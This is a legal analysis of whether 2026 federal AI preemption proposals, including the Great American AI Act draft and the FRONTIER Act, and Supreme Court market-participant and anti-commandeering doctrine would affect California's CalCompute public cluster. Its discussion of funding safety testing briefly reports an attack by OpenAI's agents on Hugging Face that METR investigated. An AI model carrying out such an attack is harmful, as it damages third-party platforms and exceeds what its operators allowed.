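Summaries of the clause use a different verb. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as preempting laws "specifically *targeting*" the development of AI models. The difference hardly matters for SB 53's safety duties, since a rule on how companies manage the risks of their models both regulates development and targets it. It could matter a lot for CalCompute, because "target" can simply mean to aim at something, as when a government targets a grant at small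 farms. In that sense, a plan to give researchers computers to train models might well target AI development.

The word "regulating" would bind a court. The draft's findings, which explain the purpose of section 121, use "targeting" in the phrase "State *regulation* specifically targeting" model development, so even under the findings, a law would have to regulate before it could be preempted. Only the sponsors' summary omits that requirement, and the summary would have no legal force. CalCompute promotes development without regulating it, so it should be outside the clause.

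The draft's definitions support this conclusion. "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deploying it, such as setting training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The CalCompute section doesn't control any of these acts. An "artificial intelligence model" is the set of numerical values that a system learns in training. The cluster is hardware, so this definition rules out the argument, available under H.R. 1, that the cluster is itself an AI system.

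The draft is harsher than H.R. 1 in one respect. The House moratorium would have stopped states only from *enforcing* their laws, while section 121 would also stop them from keeping a preempted law in effect. If the clause did apply to the CalCompute section, that section would be invalid for three years whether or not California had funded it.

### Exceptions that do little for CalCompute

Section 121 has three exceptions, and none mentions computing, infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. They protect:

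- laws of general applicability and existing remedies under state common law;
- laws that apply to activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, including the use of products built on it;
- powers that the draft itself gives to states, such as a state attorney general's power to sue large developers, and state laws that support those powers.

A plan for one AI cluster is not a general law, and the draft gives states no powers over public computing. The exception for deployment might protect CalCompute's work running finished models, but training comes before deployment. If a court decided that the CalCompute section regulated development, the exceptions would probably not protect it. California would have to rely on the limits of the ban instead.

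The plan's eventual terms of use could cause more trouble. Under section 121, anyone who trains or substantially modifies a model is a developer, regardless of size, so a graduate student who fine-tuned a small model on CalCompute would count as one. If California passed a law requiring every user to complete a safety evaluation before training a model, the law would govern what developers do before deployment, which is close to the core of the draft's definition of development. California could answer that it was setting conditions for using its own machines and left developers free to train models elsewhere. A rule against overloading the machines would carry much less risk, because it would apply to any program run on them.

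SB 53's safety duties would be much more vulnerable to preemption than CalCompute. The draft contains federal versions of most of them, with the same revenue threshold for large developers and the same deadlines for reporting incidents. Section 121 would probably preempt California's requirement for a risk framework. The requirement for transparency reports might survive, since developers publish them when they deploy a model and the draft protects laws on activities "upon" deployment. As with H.R. 1, much would depend on whether a court judged each provision of SB 53 separately.

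The sponsors defended preemption for reasons unrelated to public computing. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China. Trahan emphasized protection for workers and accountability for the most powerful systems.

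The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft, and that the draft would preempt a California law on training data. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The White House supported preemption but had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the draft contained many of them.

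### A federal program that resembles CalCompute

Section 423 of the draft would formally establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data and training for people who study AI. The National Science Foundation would have a year to set it up. Two of its purposes, which are nearly the same as CalCompute's, are to "advance the development" of AI and to give researchers, students and small businesses better access to AI resources.

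The two programs would also serve similar people. NAIRR would be open to US-based researchers, educators and students at universities and nonprofits, and to those at private companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. It would provide some computing for free and could sell more at a price based on cost. NAIRR could accept private donations, as CalCompute could if it were placed within the University of California. The section headed "NAIRR funding" authorizes donations but no specific amount of public money.

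NAIRR's presence in the draft makes it hard to read section 121 as a ban on state computing programs. If providing computers to researchers counted as regulating AI development, then NAIRR, which section 423 would set up, would be a regulator. Nothing in that section suggests that the drafters saw it that way, and they treated access to computing as a form of support.

Section 423 also helps answer the objection that CalCompute's preference for certain kinds of AI is meant to steer the technology. NAIRR would have to set safety and security requirements for AI systems developed with its resources, and it would reserve a significant share of its computing for projects on AI safety or other topics in the public interest. The drafters evidently believed that a public computing program could favor some kinds of work and still exist to widen access.

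A challenger could reply that Congress may do what it forbids the states to do. The draft's findings call for "uniform Federal oversight" of model development, and a state cluster with its own safety rules might make oversight less uniform. This reply is somewhat persuasive against terms of use that control how people build models, but not very persuasive against the CalCompute section itself.

The two programs also don't obviously conflict. The draft would let NAIRR accept contributions of computing resources from "Federal agencies and other entities", and would have a federal committee look for resources that could be linked. California might one day contribute time on CalCompute. The ownership models differ, because a nongovernmental organization would operate NAIRR and offer commercial cloud services along with other machines, while SB 53 calls for a platform that is fully owned and hosted.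 A researcher could use both. If Congress funded NAIRR generously, California lawmakers might see less reason to pay for their own cluster, but that would be a budget decision, not preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the safety part of their framework as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes requirements for audits, risk frameworks and incident reports that grow stricter as developers get larger. The announcement doesn't mention NAIRR or any other public computing.

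The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), section 9 would prohibit states from "imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers" over the catastrophic risks of frontier models. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary on a legislation-tracking site, lists the preempted subjects as transparency about those risks, auditing and incident reporting. SB 53's publication and reporting rules cover the first and third.

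This ban is less likely to reach CalCompute than any of the earlier ones. The CalCompute section puts no obligations on developers and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. In a later release, Rep. Lori Trahan's office described state authority over procurement as intact, which would help California if anyone objected to how it bought the machines. California's terms of use would be a problem only if they required people training frontier models to report on or audit catastrophic risks, and few users of a public cluster would work at that scale.

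The proposed surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, a possible source of money for CalCompute, is more exposed to preemption than the CalCompute section itself. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license such organizations. If developers paid the fees only because a California rule required an audit, and Congress preempted that rule, the state could lose the surcharge revenue. If they paid because federal law required an assessment, California would be adding to the cost of complying with federal law, and a developer might argue that the surcharge was itself a preempted obligation. That argument might fail, since a charge on fees is not an auditing rule, but no similar argument could be made against the CalCompute section.

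The bill could also affect a working cluster through a provision unrelated to preemption. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and took part in the suspended work. If a startup were training such a model on CalCompute, the operator would probably have to stop the job, as a commercial cloud provider would, but the plan for the cluster would remain valid.

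The narrower preemption won over some critics of the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said the draft had concerned her but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the draft to develop a better bill, and that this one would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

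### Drafts in the Senate

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose opposition had helped defeat the 2025 pause, released her own draft on March 18, two days before the White House recommendation. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that her "Trump America AI Act" generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts. If her draft also follows the White House in preempting burdensome regulation, it would not preempt CalCompute, for the reasons already given.

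In September 2026, the press reported on another Senate draft that would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm), create a power to block unsafe models, and override state laws. Press reports are the only public source for this draft, and they are not enough to determine how it would affect CalCompute. If the draft overrode only state rules on the same subjects, it would not affect a public cluster like CalCompute. If it overrode every state law relating to AI, that would probably include the CalCompute section, and California would need an exception for computing or for a state's own services.

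### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Congress had not enacted any preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026. The White House recommendation was nonbinding, and the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to two House committees on the day of its introduction and still pending there in September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

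Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected state AI laws to remain a patchwork but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that this left an opening for light regulation because many new members wanted strict rules and the administration did not.

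The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The dispute was about rules for companies, and CalCompute's best protection under the 2026 texts is that it imposes no such rules. The results in the table are inferences from the wording of each text or, for the September draft, from press reports.

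| Text | What it would preempt | Exception for computing or state use | Likely result for CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendation (March 2026) | State AI laws that impose undue burdens, including regulation of AI development | Zoning for AI infrastructure; a state's own use of AI, including in public services | Outside the ban; the state-use exception would probably help if Congress wrote a broader one |
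| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | None | Outside the ban; terms of use that control how people train models would be at risk |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | New state obligations on AI developers over catastrophic risk | State procurement authority stays intact, according to Trahan's office | Outside the ban; the proposed surcharge on verification fees is less secure |
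| Senate draft (September 2026) | State laws, to an extent that press reports leave unclear | Unknown | Depends on the wording of the override |

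## Supreme Court cases on preemption and a state's own services

The main House draft of June 2026 has no exception for public computing, and a future Congress could pass a broader ban. CalCompute might be safe even then, because the Supreme Court has often treated what a state does with its own agencies and property differently from what it requires of private companies. The decisions concern telephone service, a sewage project, union organizing, sports betting and drivers' records. No court is known to have applied them to a public AI computing program, so they bear on CalCompute only by analogy.

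### Missouri's cities and the clear-statement rule

In 1996 Congress tried to open telephone markets to competition. Section 253 of the Communications Act provides that no state or local law may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting the ability of any entity" to offer telecommunications service. The next year Missouri barred its municipalities from offering such service. The word "entity" seems to cover cities, so Missouri municipalities asked the FCC to preempt the law. The FCC refused, although three of its five commissioners urged Congress to clarify what it had meant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025).

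The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), and the Court ruled 8 to 1 for Missouri (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2004).

Justice David Souter's majority opinion relied partly on the odd results of preempting such a law. A city has only the powers its state gives it, so lifting a ban would not by itself let the city sell anything. Souter wrote that "freedom is not authority". Preemption would have let cities enter the business only in some states, depending on the rest of each state's code.

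Souter also relied on the rule that courts should treat with "great skepticism" any reading of a federal statute that interferes with "the States' arrangements for conducting their own governments", unless Congress has plainly called for it. "Any entity" could mean only private entities or could include public ones, and under this rule that ambiguity was enough for Missouri to win.

The rule comes from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). Missouri's constitution required judges to retire at 70, and several sued under federal age discrimination law. The Court upheld the retirement age because Congress had not made it "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute" that the law covered state judges. In 1985, the Court had stopped trying to define areas of state activity that Congress could not regulate, and had left states to protect themselves through the political process. The encyclopedia entry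 *Gregory v. Ashcroft* describes the clear-statement rule as a supplement to that protection.

The CalCompute section looks like a state's arrangement for conducting its own government. It assigns a task to a state agency, creates a body to carry it out and gives preference to a public university as the host. A federal ban on state laws "regulating" AI does not plainly reach any of these provisions.

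Under *Nixon*, Congress must say clearly that it means to limit a state's control of its own public bodies. Naming the states in such a ban is not enough, because any preemption clause has to name them as lawmakers in order to work. Section 253 also referred to any "State or local statute", and the Court still found it unclear.

A challenger could look for that step in the House moratorium's exception, which protected laws that streamline "procurement". The challenger could argue that Congress would not need to protect laws about government purchasing unless the ban otherwise covered them. This inference is fair, but an exception that only implies coverage is hardly an unmistakably clear statement of it.

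In *Nixon*, the Court ruled against municipalities that wanted to provide a public service, but it did so to protect Missouri's right to choose whether they could. California's choice to provide a public cluster is likewise a decision about its own government, so the Court's reasoning may support it.

The harder objection is that renting computers to startups is commerce. The FCC made a similar argument in 2015, when it tried to preempt Tennessee and North Carolina laws that limited where city-owned broadband networks could operate. It argued that the states were regulating interstate communications, not merely organizing their governments. In *State of North Carolina v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that a law can do both, and that the clear-statement rule applies when it does.

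One of the three judges, Helene White, would have treated purely commercial rules differently. North Carolina required cities to price their service as if they had a private company's costs, and White thought the FCC could preempt this rule without a clear statement because it was purely commercial. Under her approach, the consortium and the preference for the University of California would be well protected, but the prices CalCompute charged startups would be less protected.

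The Sixth Circuit also treated the clear-statement rule as separate from the general presumption against preemption. This helps California because that presumption may not apply to an express preemption clause.

Congress could probably satisfy the clear-statement rule by writing, for example, that a ban covers "computing facilities that a State owns or operates". Neither court decided whether the Constitution would allow a statute that plainly overrode a state's control of municipal networks. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have let Congress free local governments from state law in other settings, such as a dispute over how a county could spend federal payments. The rule makes it unlikely that a loosely worded AI bill would preempt CalCompute by accident, but it gives much less protection if Congress sets out to block the cluster.

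### Boston Harbor and the state as owner

Even a clear ban on state regulation of AI may not cover how a state manages its own property, which the Supreme Court has held is not always regulation. The best example for California is *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*.

A lawsuit over pollution in the harbor forced the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority to clean it up. The authority paid for the construction, set the terms for bidders and would own the new treatment plants. Its project manager, Kaiser Engineers, negotiated an agreement with construction unions to prevent labor disputes during the work. The authority then required every successful bidder to follow that agreement. An association of nonunion contractors sued, arguing that the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on unions,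 preempted the requirement. An appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993). The syllabus (the official summary) explains that the NLRA preempts state labor regulation, and that a state acting as a proprietor is not regulating. A private developer could have insisted on the same labor agreement. Without some sign from Congress, the Court would not infer that a public owner had less freedom than a private one to manage its property when "pursuing a purely proprietary interest".

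Lawyers call a state in this position a *market participant*. In an opinion defending state laws that withdrew public money from certain investments, the Justice Department described proprietary powers as those a state holds "in common with other persons and entities". Only governments have regulatory power. Anybody with enough money can buy chips, put them in a building and let other people use them, so California would need no governmental power to build CalCompute except the power to raise the money.

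The phrase "purely proprietary interest" is a problem for CalCompute, though. Massachusetts wanted its contractors to finish a large project without strikes. The CalCompute section calls for safe and ethical AI, which is a broader public goal than any developer's interest in finishing on time.

California could reply that the harbor cleanup also had a public purpose. The decision depended on why the authority put the labor requirement in its contracts, not on why it wanted clean water. A court taking the same approach to CalCompute would look at the reason for each condition placed on users, and the goal of widening access to computing would not make every condition regulatory.

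### Gould, Brown and conditions on public money

In two other cases a state described itself as merely a buyer or spender, and the Court disagreed.

*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) concerned a Wisconsin law that barred state agencies from buying from repeat violators of the NLRA. A company lost the state's business for three years if courts had enforced orders against it in three separate cases within five years, even if the violations had nothing to do with the goods Wisconsin was buying. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers. The Court unanimously held that the NLRA preempted the law, because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish labor violations and adding a penalty to the ones Congress had chosen.

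*Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) is closer to CalCompute because it concerned a rule about the use of the state's own money. A California law prohibited employers from using certain state funds "to assist, promote, or deter union organizing". It applied to employers that received state grants, or more than $10,000 a year in state program funds, according to SCOTUSblog's *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008). California argued that it was refusing to subsidize either side.

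The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the NLRA preempted these restrictions. The majority concluded that the state was pursuing a labor policy rather than trying to buy goods or services efficiently. VanHofwegen notes in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown*, a case brief for law students, that the law still let employers spend state money on giving unions access to their premises and on voluntary union recognition agreements. Those exceptions made it hard to present the law as neutral.

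Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion Recap* reports that Breyer called the choice between regulator and market participant a "false dichotomy", because a state can also appropriate money without acting as either. That description would fit CalCompute well, since lawmakers would be funding a service for public policy reasons. But it comes from a dissent, which courts need not follow.

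California can't defend every CalCompute condition by pointing out that it owns the machines, because in *Brown* it owned the money and the Court still held its conditions on that money preempted.

### Two possible terms of use

CalCompute has no terms of use yet, but two invented examples show where these cases might divide a state service from state regulation.

Suppose the first rule rations computing time when the cluster is full by giving university researchers priority and limiting each startup to 5,000 GPU-hours a month. Any owner of scarce equipment has to decide who may use it and for how long, and private cloud companies also set quotas. The rule doesn't restrict what a startup does on other computers. It is close to *Boston Harbor*, and a federal ban on regulating AI would very probably not affect it.

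If the rule put Californians first, an out-of-state company might separately argue that it violated the Constitution's limits on state discrimination against interstate commerce. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Court let South Dakota reserve cement from a state-owned plant for its residents during a shortage, because the state was selling its own product. *Reeves* would help California defend a local preference, at least while Congress had not forbidden one. It would also help against the interstate commerce claims that the 2025 executive order encourages the Justice Department to bring.

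A second hypothetical rule could refuse computing time to any company that fails a state safety standard. The standard would require a company to publish a risk framework and pass a safety review for every model it offers, wherever it trained the model. This rule would be much closer to *Gould* because California would be withholding a benefit over conduct unrelated to the company's use of the cluster.

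The rule would be especially vulnerable if Congress had preempted SB 53's safety duties, because California would then be using computing time to promote compliance with standards it could no longer enforce directly. Wisconsin lost even though Gould was free to sell to other customers, so a startup's freedom to rent computers elsewhere might not save California's rule.

A narrower safety rule would be easier to defend. California might refuse to run jobs that attack other computers, or require users to secure the models they store on the cluster. These conditions protect the machines and other users, and a careful private owner could impose them. A rule that users must test each model trained on CalCompute for catastrophic risks is harder to classify. It applies only to the use of the state's property, but if lawmakers adopted it to advance California's general AI safety policy, *Brown* suggests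 that a court could treat it as regulation.

A condition would therefore be easier for California to defend if officials had justified it by scarce chips, security or maintenance, and easier to challenge if they had said it would make the AI industry safer. Senator Wiener's descriptions of CalCompute as a place for research into safe deployment are less of a problem for the state, because choosing to fund a kind of research is different from making a company's access depend on its behavior elsewhere.

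### How far the market participant cases extend beyond labor law

*Boston Harbor*, *Gould* and *Brown* all interpret the National Labor Relations Act. Courts inferred the relevant kinds of preemption from that law's structure and purpose, so they had some freedom to decide that it did not apply to a state acting as an owner. An AI statute would probably have an express preemption clause, and a judge might be less willing to add an exception that Congress had left out.

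The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made that argument in a brief for *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013). It objected that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, had added a market participant exception to an express preemption clause in a federal trucking law. Los Angeles had required trucking companies at its port to sign agreements to submit parking plans and display a phone number for complaints. The city enforced this requirement with criminal penalties against terminal operators that admitted trucks from companies without an agreement.

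The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted both requirements, because the city had used a power that no private landlord has. But it still distinguished owners from regulators. The trucking law preempted state provisions with the "force and effect of law", and the Court read those words as covering a state acting as a regulator, not as an ordinary participant in a market.

This reasoning should also apply to the House moratorium's phrase "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating". It would be harder to apply to a ban on every state law "relating to" AI, so California might have to rely on the clear-statement rule. The case is also a reason for CalCompute's operator to enforce its terms as a private provider would, by closing an account, because fines or criminal penalties would make the terms look like regulation. The market participant cases do not protect the proposed surcharge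 on verification fees, because only a government can impose such a surcharge.

### A federal ban on public clusters after Murphy

If Congress expressly barred states from creating or operating a public AI cluster, California could no longer rely on the clear-statement rule or on the argument that a cluster is not regulation. It would have to argue that the ban itself was unconstitutional.

The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and businesses directly, but does not let it order states to regulate them. The Supreme Court has enforced this rule against *commandeering* in several cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a requirement that state legislatures pass a particular kind of law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down an order that local officers check the backgrounds of people buying handguns.

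*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) extended the rule to laws that tell legislatures what *not* to do. A federal statute, quoted in the opinion, made it unlawful for states to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" betting on sports. New Jersey wanted to allow such betting, and several sports leagues sued to stop it. The Court struck down the ban on authorization. According to Justia's summary, the Court saw no difference between forcing a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one.

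The leagues' side defended the ban as ordinary preemption. The Court rejected this defense because a valid preemption provision must regulate private actors, and the ban was a command to state legislatures.

The wording of a preemption clause does not determine whether it passes this test, and many valid clauses begin with "no State may". In *Murphy*, the Court explained that a clause barring states from regulating airline fares gives airlines a right to set their own fares, subject only to federal rules. The House moratorium could have passed the test for the same reason, since it would have freed AI companies from state requirements.

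A ban on public clusters would give private companies no comparable freedom, because developers could train models and cloud providers could rent out machines whether or not CalCompute existed. The ban would look more like an order to California than a rule for private conduct. Even if Congress described it as giving cloud providers a right to be free of public competition, that right would consist entirely of a limit on what the state may do.

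If the federal ban prohibited California from authorizing or funding a cluster, it would closely resemble the provision struck down in *Murphy*, and California would probably win. The outcome is less certain if the ban prohibited California from operating one. The betting statute also prohibited states from operating betting schemes, but the Court never decided whether that part was valid alone. It struck down the rest of the statute because it found the provisions were not severable, as SCOTUSblog's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) notes. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have kept the ban on state-run betting as a proper use of Congress's power over commerce.

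### Reno v. Condon and rules for every owner

Congress has more freedom to regulate a state when it takes part in a market. In the 1990s many states sold the personal information that drivers gave to motor vehicle departments. Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year this way. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act restricted disclosure of this information and limited what private buyers could do with it. A state department with a policy or practice of substantial noncompliance risked a civil penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

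South Carolina challenged the act, arguing that it forced state employees to learn and apply complicated federal rules. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that compliance would take time and effort, but unanimously upheld the act because it regulated states "as the owners of data bases" and did not tell South Carolina how to regulate its citizens.

California would be the owner of a computing cluster in much the same sense. If Congress required every large cluster to meet a security standard or keep records of its customers, CalCompute would have to comply. California couldn't avoid the requirement by arguing that it would create extra work for state staff or force lawmakers to amend the CalCompute section. The Court had already rejected a similar objection in *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988), which upheld federal limits on how states issue bonds.

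*Condon* gives less support to a ban that applies only to public clusters. South Carolina had argued that Congress may regulate states only through laws that also apply to private parties. The Court did not decide whether that was correct, because the privacy act also covered private resellers. In *Murphy*, the Court described the principle as allowing Congress to regulate evenhandedly an activity in which both states and private actors engage. A law that prohibited California's cluster but no private ones would not be evenhanded. California would have the better argument against such a law, but the question is still open.

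A ban that applied evenhandedly to state and private computing clusters would avoid this difficulty, but it would defeat the purpose of a law meant to promote American AI.

Congress could instead offer California money not to build the cluster. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld part of a state's federal highway money if people under 21 could legally buy alcohol there. South Dakota let people aged 19 and over buy weak beer, according to the excerpt published by the National Constitution Center.

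*Conditions on Federal Funding* (Henning and Conover 2021), a brief for Wisconsin legislators, describes Congress's power to attach conditions to federal funding as broad but notes that courts have recognized limits, including when a condition arguably compels a state to act. Congress could probably bar the recipient of a modest AI infrastructure grant from running its own cluster. If Congress threatened to withhold all of the University of California's federal research money, the university would have a stronger claim of coercion, but it would also have a strong reason to give up the cluster before any court ruled.

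## CalCompute in 2026: no state money, a volunteer consortium and a plan to fund safety testing

California's budget, not federal law, kept CalCompute from starting in 2026. Lawmakers did consider money for a different part of SB 53. The California Senate Budget Committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for April 23 lists a request from the Department of Technology for one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time money, mainly to review the act's definitions of frontier models and developers each year and report to the Legislature. Committee staff recommended approval. That money would not bring the CalCompute section into operation.

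The committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for May 28 lists five items for GovOps, the agency that would house the statutory consortium. Two of them are $4 million a year for a teaching grant program and $3.6 million for a new civil rights office, but none is for CalCompute. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that the state omitted the project from the budget during a May review. CalCompute isn't among the GovOps items on the April agenda either, so the state probably declined to add it rather than cutting an existing proposal. Both agendas are consistent with StateScoop's account, though neither is the budget act.

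The state did spend money on AI elsewhere. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists $7.2 million for using generative AI to study traffic and make state highways safer. The same budget took back the state's contribution ($25 million, according to the May agenda) to a semiconductor design center in Sunnyvale. The center was no longer going forward because federal policy had changed, so the federal government can evidently end a state technology project without preempting any law.

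### A consortium of volunteers

With no state money coming, an outside group decided to write the CalCompute report itself. Daniel Romo, who directs the group, which calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, told StateScoop that the group was already working with GovOps and had the contacts it needed. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo said. The group includes researchers from seven California universities, including Stanford and the University of Southern California, and participants from Empire AI, New York's public cluster.

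This was a change of plan. In May 2026 the group, using the name UC CalCompute Coalition, was still taking applications on its website from people who wanted it to nominate them for the statutory consortium's 14 seats. The group explained there that nobody could fill those seats until the Legislature appropriated money, and it was lobbying for the appropriation.

The volunteers are working on a very small budget. Using the name CalCompute on a crowdfunding page, the group asked for about $3,700 for AI writing and research tools and $10,000 to rent computing power. On the page, it divides the work into three phases that follow SB 53's list of required contents. The first covers the computing California already has, what a public cluster would cost, and the point at which owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them. The second covers governance and who may use the cluster, and the third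 covers workers and partnerships. The group planned to finish by January 1, 2027, the date in the statute. Romo told StateScoop that the group also hopes to keep updating its map of the state's computing resources after that.

### Very little law to preempt

The fundraising page correctly says that the group is "not a government agency", but it also says the group has "the mandate" to do this work. SB 53 gives that mandate to the statutory consortium, which can't exist until the state appropriates money for it. GovOps's approval doesn't change this, because an agency can't waive a statutory condition.

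The volunteers' report will therefore have no special legal status. It won't satisfy the reporting requirement in SB 53, which is dormant, or prevent the statutory consortium from submitting its one report. If lawmakers fund the section later, state officials will still have to appoint that consortium's members, who could adopt the volunteers' work or start again. The Legislature could also skip the consortium and pass a new law to build a cluster, using the volunteers' report as evidence.

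The only CalCompute law in California is inoperative, and the only CalCompute work under way is private. A nonprofit's report is not law, so Congress cannot preempt it. Even if Congress barred every state law relating to AI, the First Amendment would protect the volunteers' right to publish their findings and send them to state officials. A ban would matter when the state tried to act on the report.

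### Computers the universities run without SB 53

California's public universities can own AI computers without the CalCompute section. The University of California, San Diego already has the San Diego Supercomputer Center. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), a CalMatters story, reported that the state's higher education systems are considering new data centers and their own alternatives to ChatGPT and Claude. The California Community Colleges system wants $21 million from the state next year for an AI network that relies less on outside companies. According to its proposal, the network would cost a "fraction" of what commercial products do. The University of California is considering something similar but hasn't formally proposed it, and California State University described its talks with the other two systems as "initial conversations".

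The University of California and state agencies still buy AI from companies. The university announced another deal in November to give students ChatGPT. In June, Governor Newsom announced a contract with Anthropic that lets state agencies buy its Claude assistant at half price.

The community colleges' plan would fit more easily than CalCompute within the House moratorium's exception for laws that facilitate the "deployment or operation" of AI. A network that gives students a working chatbot clearly operates AI, while a research cluster might spend most of its time on training. An appropriation for the colleges would probably not make the CalCompute section operative, though, because the money would be for a different project.

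These plans also mean that California could still provide public computing if Congress blocked the CalCompute section. The University of California's governing board can decide to buy machines without a new statute. To prevent that, Congress would have to target publicly owned AI computers in general, which would also affect many other state universities.

### GovOps proposes a cluster for testing AI

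In November 2026 GovOps proposed a different reason for building CalCompute. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, had given the agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The order listed four subjects: placing outside verifiers inside AI companies, having verifiers check the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report. None concerned public computing, so GovOps apparently added CalCompute on its own initiative.

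The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16. It calls for a publicly owned and operated CalCompute, according to StateScoop. The cluster could give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund it. CalCompute is a minor part of the package. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) leads with mandatory safety standards, ongoing independent oversight, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

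SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, created independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state will certify to assess AI models and systems for safety. A California Assembly committee analysis described them as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond the minimum the law requires. Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. The governor's order requires GovOps to publish its application criteria by May 1, 2027, and the state must certify organizations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The November report would go further than SB 813 by requiring companies to undergo independent testing.

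There is a good case for publicly funded testing. The Next Web reported that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and the model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI influenced the findings. Still, an investigator who relies on free access from a company can continue only as long as the company allows it. A university researcher with less standing than METR might not get free access at all.

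*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, similarly warned that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", because the companies hold much of the technical knowledge about AI risks. Charging developers is also somewhat fair, since their models create the need for testing, and it would spare CalCompute from competing with schools and housing for money every year.

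But a cluster would solve only part of the problem that METR faced. Outsiders can usually use the leading commercial models only through the developers' own computers. CalCompute could run a closed model only if the developer supplied a copy, and few would do so willingly because a leak could expose their most valuable property. Without copies, researchers could use the cluster to test open models, which anyone can download, and to run the software that manages and scores tests. They would still need access from the companies to test closed models, though the state could buy it with some of the surcharge money.

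### From helping AI to checking it

California would need a new law to carry out the GovOps plan. A court would apply any federal ban to that law as well as to the dormant CalCompute section, so the outcome would depend heavily on how the Legislature wrote the new law.

The House exception covered only laws whose primary purpose and effect were to help AI. The existing section emphasizes research and access, although a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) had already mentioned safety testing. Wider access could remain the primary purpose if the new law built the same cluster and reserved a fifth of its computing time for testing. But if the law built the cluster to support the verification system, its primary purpose would be oversight, and the exception would probably not apply.

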